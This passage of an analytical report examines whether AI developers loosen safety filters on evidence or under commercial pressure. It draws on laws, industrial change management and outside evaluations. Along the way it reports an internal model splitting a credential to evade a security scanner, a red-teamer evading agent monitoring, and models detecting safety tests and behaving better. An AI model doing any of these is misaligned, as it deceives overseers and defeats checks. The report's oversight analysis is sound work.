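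He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. A refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, for example, costs sales but may please American officials. Mowshowitz doesn't regard any of them as a scheme, but he thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

The delay of the Mythos-class models is probably the most persuasive item. Anthropic first had such models in February 2026 but made none generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Leads in this industry are valuable but don't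 last, and by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Every company needs some time to prepare a model for sale, so only the delay beyond what Anthropic would have needed anyway counts as a sacrifice. Amodei doesn't estimate that extra delay in his account. A profit-seeking company might also have held back a model that could help criminals attack its own customers. Even so, four months is a long time to keep a leading product off the market, and a company that ignored safety would probably have released it sooner.

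Anthropic's record changes the odds one should start with when judging a particular loosening, such as the narrower biology filter of August. If the record makes evidence three times as likely as pressure to be the reason, before anyone looks at the August change itself, the chance of pressure starts at 25% instead of 50%. The absence of a criterion published in advance then raises that chance to about 38%, which removes about half of the reassurance the record provided.

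The record is even weaker evidence of whether the new filter works. Holding back Mythos suggests that Anthropic cares about misuse, but a company that cares can still train a classifier badly or test it on the wrong requests. Only tests of the filter would reveal that. Amodei cites strict biology safeguards as a sacrifice, but the August change made one of them less strict. The remaining safeguards are still costly, and he says rivals sometimes use them to win customers. The work Anthropic kept blocking in August is better evidence about that change than anything it gave up in February, because the company faced the same customers and complaints when it decided what to keep blocking and what to allow.

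Past sacrifices also become less reliable evidence of a company's priorities as its circumstances change. By late October Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and a company may behave differently once it has outside shareholders to satisfy.

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good makes the company's motives even harder to judge. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly, and others have to follow. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. On this view, keeping customers contributes to safety, so Anthropic could sincerely give a safety reason for almost any loosening that helps it compete. The theory would be more informative if it also specified when Anthropic should accept falling behind. The Mythos delay shows that the company will sometimes accept a smaller lead, but not that it would accept losing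 the lead.

### Whether the developer also tightens

A developer that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its safeguards to its own disadvantage. OpenAI did so in August 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, and after finding preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, it paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to secure its research environments, test them with its own attacks, and expand its monitoring.

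In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run was still on hold, with no announced end date for the hold, although other training had resumed after the two-week pause reported in headlines. "Our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold", the company wrote in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It would first do smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned.

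The pause was expensive and came at an awkward time. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that the pause could put them on different release schedules. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But by September 2 it had also disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

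The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can act against its short-term interest, but weaker evidence that it acts on evidence alone, because by August it was under pressure to tighten its safeguards. Its models had attacked another company, the attack had made news worldwide, and safety experts had been saying since July that OpenAI's framework required a halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company worried only about its reputation before a share sale might have paused too.

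A less famous case is more telling because there was probably much less outside pressure to act. OpenAI describes a long-running model, in use inside the company, that hid a credential from a security scanner by splitting it up and reassembling it later. It wrote openly in its notes that this was to get around the scanner. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model because of incidents like this, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

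Outsiders can also compare how much evidence a developer requires to loosen a safeguard with how much it requires to tighten one. When a missed harm is much worse than a wrongful block, tightening should require less. OpenAI met this standard in August, when it acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might have crossed a threshold. In February, without a robust test for long-range autonomy, it had accepted indirect tests and its own experts' judgement as enough to go ahead. If a company repeatedly loosens safeguards on thin evidence but tightens them only after an incident, pressure is a likely explanation.

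### Whether motive matters at all

Some people would say a developer's motive for loosening a safeguard doesn't matter. If most of the questions a filter blocks are harmless and a narrower filter is equally safe, users are better off with the narrower one, whatever the developer's motive. A sincere mistake can also hurt as many people as a cynical decision. Karnofsky's request to judge changes on their merits fits this view.

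In practice, an accusation about motive is almost impossible to refute, because a company can publish a miss rate but not its state of mind. Such accusations also punish candour. OpenAI and Anthropic gave critics material by writing about competition in their policies, and a rival that felt the same pressure but wrote nothing would have looked better.

This is persuasive when the evidence is public. When it isn't, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word, and how far they should trust it depends partly on the developer's motive. Suppose two developers each announce that their tests found a loosened filter to be safe, and publish nothing else. Before the announcements, outsiders thought each filter was as likely to be safe as unsafe. The first developer follows the evidence, and would make this announcement for 95% of safe filters and 10% of unsafe ones. The second is under pressure,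 so it tests for less time and settles doubts in its own favour. It would announce the same result for 95% of safe filters and 80% of unsafe ones.

After the announcements, outsiders should put the chance that the filter is safe at about 90% for the first developer and about 54% for the second, the latter barely higher than before. The estimates can differ this much even if the two announcements are identical and neither company lied.

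If outsiders could run a decisive test on both filters, motive would no longer affect how they judged these two changes, but it would still help them predict the next one.

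## Written reasons: what laws and other industries demand

A developer that writes down its reasons before it loosens a safeguard can't easily invent better ones later. California, New York and the European Union have passed or adopted rules requiring large AI developers to explain some changes in writing. But these rules mostly cover safety frameworks, not the filters and refusal rules that users run into, and they usually let the developer explain a change after making it.

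### The duty to justify a change

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or list what a justification must contain. It doesn't require test results, an estimate of the risk or anyone's approval. As the text reads, a company could meet the requirement by writing that its rivals were pulling ahead.

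Inventing a reason is riskier, because the act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in the framework or anywhere else, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Citing tests that were never run therefore exposes a developer to liability, but making a reasonable mistake or openly admitting to competitive pressure probably doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's duty almost word for word. The main difference is a new state office that can make rules, including rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use that power to require better reasons than the statute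 does.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A signatory that updates its safety framework has to write a changelog explaining how and why. It also has to write a report on each covered model explaining why the risks are acceptable, and update the report if something materially undermines that justification. If the developer's own deliberate change to the model undermines it, the developer has to finish updating the report before releasing the change.

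| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change | A "material" change to the framework | The same | Any framework update, or anything that materially undermines the safety case for a model |
| When the reasons are due | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within five business days of confirming a framework update; before release for a deliberate model change that undermines the safety case |
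| Who sees them | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office in full; the public sees a summary at most |
| Who judges them | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue over violations | The same | The AI Office can |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

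Developers can redact the American documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Even so, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

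The American penalties are also tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour, and its maximum EU penalty would be about $600 million. New York's penalties were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but lawmakers cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

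### Most loosenings fall outside

When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it changed a classifier, not its framework, so California's 30-day duty almost certainly didn't apply. A separate duty requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments for any "substantially modified version" of a model. But the filter runs outside the model, and the developer decides when a modification is substantial.

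The American laws apply even less to OpenAI's relaxed mental-health limits. Both states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, and involves weapons, crime by an unsupervised model or loss of control. Harm to many people in separate chatbot conversations doesn't meet that definition.

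The EU Code comes closer because it covers safeguards such as filters, and a much weaker filter could undermine the case that a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for California and the EU, accepts the duty to make updates, which might be triggered, for example, by further training or riskier uses of a model. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether its case still holds. If it concludes that a narrower filter is just as safe, it may not need to update anything.

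The American definition of catastrophic risk doesn't count information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information is already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. This baseline is stricter than the one in OpenAI's competitor clause, but it only determines which risks the law covers and doesn't stop a developer from loosening a safeguard because a rival has.

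### Anthropic's separate framework for the law

A duty to explain changes to "the framework" also depends on which document counts as the framework. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and named it as the document that meets the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which made more detailed promises, stayed voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote that policy and dropped its implied promise to pause.

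Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In her view, the law can enforce only the vague framework, not the detailed promises in the policy. She adds that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, since the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

Anthropic defends the split by saying that the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is partly reasonable, because if every ambitious promise became enforceable, a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. The compliance framework may be thin on safeguards, but it covers more dangers than the voluntary policy does. It includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Williams and Freund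 found missing from the February rewrite, and by July Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to it.

In the same December post, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep developers' transparency practices from being "abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. When Anthropic abandoned the pause, it published far more explanation than SB 53 would have required, so readers lost little from the separate filing on that occasion.

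The filing did affect enforcement. If the voluntary policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have broken the law by going ahead with a model that the policy required it to hold back. It could have avoided this by amending the policy first and publishing a justification within 30 days. Because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a promise but not for deleting it, a company has a reason to delete any promise it expects to break.

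OpenAI has made a similar split. Its legal document commits it to "appropriate" safeguards, while the separate Preparedness Framework is more specific and includes the competitor clause and its four conditions. Under the legal document, OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates, and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight". The document doesn't require either body to approve them.

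SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow "a" framework, which suggests that one is enough. But a critic could argue that the voluntary documents count too, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls it. The courts don't appear to have settled the point.

### Changing an alarm in a chemical plant

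Since 1992, US plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to work out their reasons for a change before making it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this rule, known as management of change (29 CFR 1910.119(l)).

A 1974 accident in England shows why such rules exist. Staff at a chemical works in Flixborough found a crack in one of the reactors and bypassed it with a temporary pipe to restart production within days. They sketched the design in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody did the proper engineering calculations. Two months later the bypass failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

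Suppose a plant in the United States has an alarm that sounds when a reactor reaches 150°C. The alarm keeps going off for harmless reasons and stopping production, so the manager wants to raise the limit to 160°C. The plant first has to decide whether this is a change under the rule. It is, because a new alarm limit doesn't fall under the exemption for a "replacement in kind", which means swapping a part for another that meets the same design specification.

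Before making the change, the plant has to address five matters:

1. **The technical basis.** An engineer explains why the limit was 150°C and why 160°C would do. Say the reaction becomes uncontrollable at 190°C.
2. **The effect on safety and health.** If the temperature can rise by 2°C a minute, operators will have 15 minutes to react instead of 20.
3. **Operating procedures.** The instructions for responding to the alarm may have to change, since there is less time.
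4. **The time period.** The new limit may be permanent, or it may last only until a better sensor arrives.
5. **Authorization.** The plant's written procedure determines who has to approve the change.

The plant must then inform and train the affected workers before it restarts the process, and update its safety information and instructions. For larger modifications, it must also carry out a safety review before start-up.

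The rule doesn't prohibit the manager's commercial motive of avoiding lost production, but that motive doesn't count as a technical basis. Someone has to write down that operators will lose five minutes, and someone has to accept that loss.

OSHA doesn't approve these changes in advance. The company keeps the file, which workers and their representatives can ask to see and inspectors can examine. By contrast, California's AI law requires developers to publish their justification but lets them write it after the change.

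People don't always follow the procedures they have. At BP's refinery in Texas City, managers used a change review when they placed an office trailer near a hazardous unit, but contractors moved in before the company had dealt with the review's open safety questions. In March 2005, an explosion at the unit killed 15 people in and around the trailers.

### Numerical limits in nuclear power

In nuclear power, the regulator judges the reasons and has numbers to judge them by. An operator that wants to change the terms of its plant's licence must apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If it supports the application with a risk calculation, it can use Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998 and last substantially revised in 2018. The guide is non-binding advice on what the NRC will accept.

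The operator first defines the change and identifies which parts of the plant and its licence it affects. The operator then carries out an engineering analysis, which has to address five principles. The change should comply with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It should preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on one another, and leave enough safety margin. Any increase in risk should be small, and the operator should monitor the effects afterwards.

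The guide measures the size of the increase mainly by core damage frequency, the expected number per reactor per year of accidents that severely damage the fuel.

| Increase per reactor per year | The NRC's usual position |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | It will consider the change, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | It will consider the change if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
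| More than 1 in 100,000 | It will not normally consider the change |

Suppose a plant's total is 20 in a million, and the operator wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. If this adds 4 in a million, the total rises to 24. The increase is in the middle band and the total is well below 100 in a million (1 in 10,000), so the NRC will consider the change. The change must also pass a second test for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early, with limits ten times lower. Even if it passes both tests, it must still satisfy the other principles.

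The operator then plans how to introduce the change and how to monitor it, for example by counting how often the remaining generators fail to start. If they fail more often than the analysis assumed, the operator has to take corrective action. The operator includes all of this in the application and can't make the change until the NRC approves it.

Two other parts of the guide would help in the disputes over AI. The NRC considers the cumulative effect of earlier changes, so an operator can't safely assume that a long series of small increases will pass. The operator is also supposed to use its analysis to find requirements that should be stricter, not just ones it would like to drop. A developer that studied its filters only where customers had complained wouldn't meet that second expectation.

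### What carries over to AI

Writing the reasons first would take an AI developer very little work, because it presumably has the test results before it decides. Naming the person who approved the change would also be easy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), AI companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". But signatories of the EU Code already have to define and document who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company, according to the institute's summary in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They should therefore be able to name who approved a change.

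Written reasons would also be more useful if they stated how long a change would last. In September 2026, Anthropic let some business customers use Fable 5 without data retention until a replacement safeguard arrived. Before allowing a similar gap in its safeguards, a chemical plant would have had to address how long the gap would last.

Monitoring is harder, because nobody complains when a filter misses a harmful request. But a developer can keep running the old filter alongside the new one, without letting it block anything, and review the requests that the two classify differently. Any harmful request that the new filter misses but the old one would have caught is in that group, which is much smaller than the total traffic.

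Restoring an old filter is much easier than rebuilding part of a plant. A developer that has kept the old version can probably switch back within minutes, though it can't take back dangerous answers people have already received.

Numerical limits like the NRC's are hard to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened at a plant by counting failures of its pumps, valves and generators and combining the failure rates. AI developers have no agreed measure of severe harm and little data on the steps that lead to it. Suppose a developer estimates that a looser filter adds a risk of 3 in a million a year, but the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The true value could then be in any of the NRC's three bands, so the limits wouldn't help anyone decide whether to loosen the filter.

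Attackers make this worse because they look for new ways to get past a filter, whereas a generator fails by accident. The nuclear industry has the same difficulty with sabotage. Its standard risk calculations generally leave out deliberate attacks, and the NRC tests plant security partly through exercises in which mock attackers try to get in. For AI misuse, attack tests like those on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter are a better model than a yearly accident rate.

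Speed is another obstacle, because a developer can update a classifier every week. Managers who had to sign a long form each time would probably stop reading it, as users of Claude Code did with permission prompts. A slow procedure would also delay urgent tightening, so in those cases the developer should be free to act first and write the reasons afterwards.

A separate nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is a partial answer. Operators can make a smaller change without prior approval if a written evaluation shows that it meets set criteria, such as no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. They keep the evaluations and send summaries to the NRC at least every two years. An AI developer could likewise log small updates in a line or two and write a full record only when an update passed a limit the developer had set beforehand.

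It would have to measure that limit from a fixed reference filter, not from last week's version. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each weekly update multiplies that rate by 1.01, the first update raises it to 5.05%, a change no ordinary test would detect. After a year, the filter misses about 8.4%.

### A change record for an invented filter

Here is an invented example of the record a developer might write for a chemistry filter that blocks too many questions from schools.

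| Entry | What the developer writes | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Change | On March 12, version 4.2 replaces 4.1. Retrained on school chemistry; rules and cutoff unchanged | Whether the developer improved the filter, lowered the bar or allowed new uses |
| Trigger | Review opened January 20 after complaints from teachers. Two school customers had left for a rival | Whether competition prompted the review |
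| Limit set in advance | January 25: no release if tests leave room for a rise of more than 1 percentage point in the miss rate | Whether the developer chose its standard before it saw the results |
| Evidence of over-blocking | February: reviewers judged 1,940 of 2,000 sampled blocks harmless | Whether the complaints pointed to a real fault |
| Misses | March 2: on the same 3,000 harmful requests, the old filter missed 60 and the new one 66 | Whether the new filter is less safe |
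| Harmless requests blocked | Down from 4.0% to 0.8% of harmless real traffic | How much users gain |
| Known jailbreaks | Of 200, the old filter let 14 through and the new one 15 | Whether a narrower filter makes old attacks more useful |
| Cumulative change | Last June's reference filter missed 45 of the 3,000. Limit: 75 | Whether small loosenings are adding up |
| Weighing | One miss counts as 10,000 wrongful blocks. Lost sales count for nothing | Which value judgements the decision depends on |
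| Objection | A tester wanted attacks spread over several conversations. Not done; added to monitoring | What the developer knew it had not tested |
| Approval | March 9: the head of safeguards, by name, who has no sales targets | Who is responsible, and whether that person gains from the change |
| Monitoring | For 12 weeks, staff check 500 answers a week that the old filter would have blocked | Whether the developer is looking for new misses |
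| Way back | Restore 4.1 within an hour if staff find two seriously harmful answers. Change lapses June 12 unless renewed | What would make the developer admit a mistake |
| Withheld | The test requests and jailbreaks | Whether secrecy covers only what would help attackers |

The six extra misses could be chance. Suppose the new filter missed 21 requests that the old one caught, and caught 15 that the old one missed. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 6 fewer misses to 18 more. Eighteen in 3,000 is 0.6 percentage points, so the update stays within the limit of 1 point. But two more updates like this one would take the filter from 66 misses to 78, past the cumulative limit of 75.

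A reader could also redo the weighing. If 20 of every million requests are harmful, a 0.6-point rise in the miss rate means 0.12 extra misses per million requests. The developer counts one miss as 10,000 wrongful blocks, so the extra misses equal 1,200 wrongful blocks, while the new filter avoids about 32,000. The answer would change only if one miss were as bad as roughly 267,000 wrongful blocks, so the developer's choice of 10,000 hardly matters here. These figures assume that attackers don't adapt, so the jailbreak and monitoring entries matter as well.

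Someone outside the company would still have to check that the entries were true and that the developer wrote them on the dates given. But a developer under pressure would find some of them awkward to fill in honestly. If it set the limit on March 3, the day after the tests, readers could see that it already knew the result. If the head of sales approved the change, or if the developer considered lost customers when making the decision, the record would include that. And if the developer had never counted the misses, it would have to leave that entry blank or write that it didn't know.

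## Who can check the developer's evidence

A developer could fill in a change record like this with false test results, or run honest tests that prove very little. Several kinds of outsider could discover either problem, but some can see much more of the evidence than others.

| Who checks | What they see | What they could learn about a loosened filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The model and its safeguards, sometimes before release | How hard the filter is to get past | They may not publish |
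| Evaluators under contract | What the developer sends them | Whether its tests support its conclusion | The developer picks the evidence |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | What the company knew when it decided | The developer can end their access |
| Annual auditors | The developer's records | Whether it followed its rules | The developer may have written those rules |
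| Groups using public documents | What the developer publishes | Whether a published commitment changed | They can't see the tests or the real reasons |

### Government testers

Government testers can attack a filter themselves instead of relying on the developer's results, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Fable 5. They can also test what a model does without a filter. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network. This kind of result helps show how much harm could follow if a filter missed a dangerous request.

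The American center that tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is in a weaker position. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more money.

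Unpublished tests can protect people if they lead a developer to fix a fault, but they don't help the public decide whether to believe the developer. ABC News points out that the US government publishes its car crash-test data.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an unusually detailed check of a developer's reasoning in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

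METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the evidence available to its staff. Anthropic gave them a private supplement containing the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. They also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. They saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees.

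METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at one in 10,000 would have ticked the same box.
- Anthropic told employees that the survey would help rule a higher safety level in or out. It put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged them towards low answers.
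- Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic went back to those five but not to the others, and most of them then agreed that the model fell short. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard.
- Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR's earlier trials with programmers had also made it sceptical of surveys that ask employees to judge AI's effect on their own work. And it saw a gap in the argument, because research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

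METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a scientific field. The private material also supported METR's conclusion but wasn't enough to establish it. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the published report alone.

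So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its stated support for it was weak. At least part of the evidence that persuaded METR, the months of public use, didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's new, looser biology filter may likewise be as safe as the company believes, even though it published no miss rate. Refuting a developer's published argument shows that the public lacks a good reason to believe it, but doesn't show that the filter is dangerous.

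METR wrote a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the 16 employees. An outsider with only the risk report could have criticised the small sample, but would not have known that the lowest answer option covered everything up to 50%.

### Evaluators inside the company

For that review, METR depended on what Anthropic chose to send. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

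OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors and thought the agreements might well satisfy a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House. But he judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, which doesn't show them what the model did inside the company during development or whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But METR (2026) had already found a weakness that questioning a finished model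 could not have revealed. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and, playing the part of a misbehaving model, got past the company's monitoring of its AI agents with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors would probably catch them planning it.

Embedded evaluators are also the only outsiders on the list with a good chance of learning why a developer loosened a safeguard. They could read the messages that led to the review, check whether anyone ran the tests before the decision, and interview the staff who objected.

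They can do this only if their terms cover it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to raise an alarm. These are sensible priorities, but none covers filters on public products, so a developer could host evaluators for a year on those terms without anyone comparing its old filter with its new one.

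Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a design for the risk of models secretly working against their developers, which would also work well for a loosened filter. The developer states a specific safety claim, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it. For example, the developer could claim that the new filter's miss rate on dangerous requests is at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. A claim that the new filter "still generally triggers on dangerous requests" would be too vague to falsify.

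### Annual audits

Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the law requires the audits, auditors won't depend on a developer's invitation as METR does. But Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards five times in three months, and at that rate a yearly audit would have to cover about 20 changes, some of them nearly a year old.

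An audit also needs a good standard, because a company can easily pass if it wrote its own rules and they demand little. Gallagher points to accounting, where a separate nonprofit board writes the rules that American companies follow, and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop technical methods to achieve them. Competition could tempt those bodies to be lenient too, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw their licences.

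Other proposals would put outsiders closer to developers' work. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California announced a plan in November 2026 that includes independent monitors for AI companies.

### What public documents can show

Anyone can compare the old and new texts of a published commitment to see whether the developer has changed it. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index includes such comparisons in a wider assessment, for which seven volunteer reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

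The index's finding that four developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause is strong because it rests on the companies' own documents. But it doesn't show why they made the changes. Anthropic would have published the same new text whether Karnofsky's arguments or fear of its rivals had persuaded the company.

The grades are harder to use than the finding. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the results and kept individual grades confidential. Anthropic got the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, despite having dropped its commitment to pause, so a developer can loosen its commitments and still get a fairly good grade. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Fable 5 launched, so its grades don't cover that model's filters.

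The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling whether a company does little or just publishes little. It sent out a survey to fill some of the gaps, but four of the nine companies didn't answer. Axios quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models like Mistral's, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute openly wants to put pressure on companies' reputations, which it can do without settling whether any particular loosening was right.

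The Midas Project's Watchtower, an online tracker with a narrower aim, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, including the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think. The tracker works best when a company has published both a clear rule and a figure showing that it broke the rule. Gallagher notes that when a rule's wording is open to argument, no independent body can resolve the dispute before the model goes on sale.

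### Models that recognise tests

Test results can be weak evidence no matter who examines them, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of harmful requests in real use but always refuses when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%. The model will appear ten times safer, although the rate in real use will still be 2%. A developer that loosened a safeguard because of this result would be acting in good faith, but the result would be misleading.

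More access doesn't solve the problem by itself. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 but still worried that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence for its good behaviour, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur. Evaluators inside a company can at least compare test results with records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

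The problem is most serious for limits that developers train into a model and for decisions to let agents act without approval. A small classifier that only scores text is much less likely to behave differently when tested, but its test results can still mislead if the test requests are easier to detect than real ones.

### Harms that are too rare to count

Outside reviewers can use a large test to narrow down a filter's miss rate, but testing can't supply the missing data on how often a missed request leads to a disaster. Suppose loosening a filter doubles the expected rate of serious incidents from one in 20 years to one in 10. The chance of a first year without an incident falls only from about 95% to 90%. So a developer that cites a year without incidents has given almost no evidence that the change was safe.

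METR could reasonably rely on the lack of bad news about Opus 4.6, because people would probably notice if a model automated a field of science. But someone who gets instructions for a weapon past a filter has a strong reason to hide it, so a lack of bad news is weaker evidence that the filter works.

### When publishing the evidence helps attackers

Developers have a reason to keep some results private. An attacker learns very little from a single miss rate, but can learn from a breakdown where the filter is weakest. If a developer reported that its filter missed 2% of harmful requests in English and 30% in some other language, attackers would switch to that language. Even an overall figure might encourage people who had given up to try again, if it showed that the new filter missed more than the old one.

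Secrecy also hides more from the public than from attackers. An attacker can find a filter's weak points by testing it, but a journalist who sent hundreds of requests about weapons would risk losing their account and perhaps facing more serious consequences.

One solution is to give the figures to a trusted reviewer who publishes only a verdict. Anthropic now describes a roughly similar arrangement with its evaluators. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see much more than the public does and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Withholding figures as commercially sensitive deserves more suspicion than withholding them as dangerous, since a company could call almost any embarrassing figure commercially sensitive.

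A verdict has to be specific to be useful. The American center's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, for example, didn't help anyone compare the old version with the new one. For a loosened filter, a reviewer could state that both filters were tested on the same secret requests and known jailbreaks, how many were used, and whether the rise in misses stayed within a limit the developer had set beforehand. None of this would tell an attacker which requests got through.

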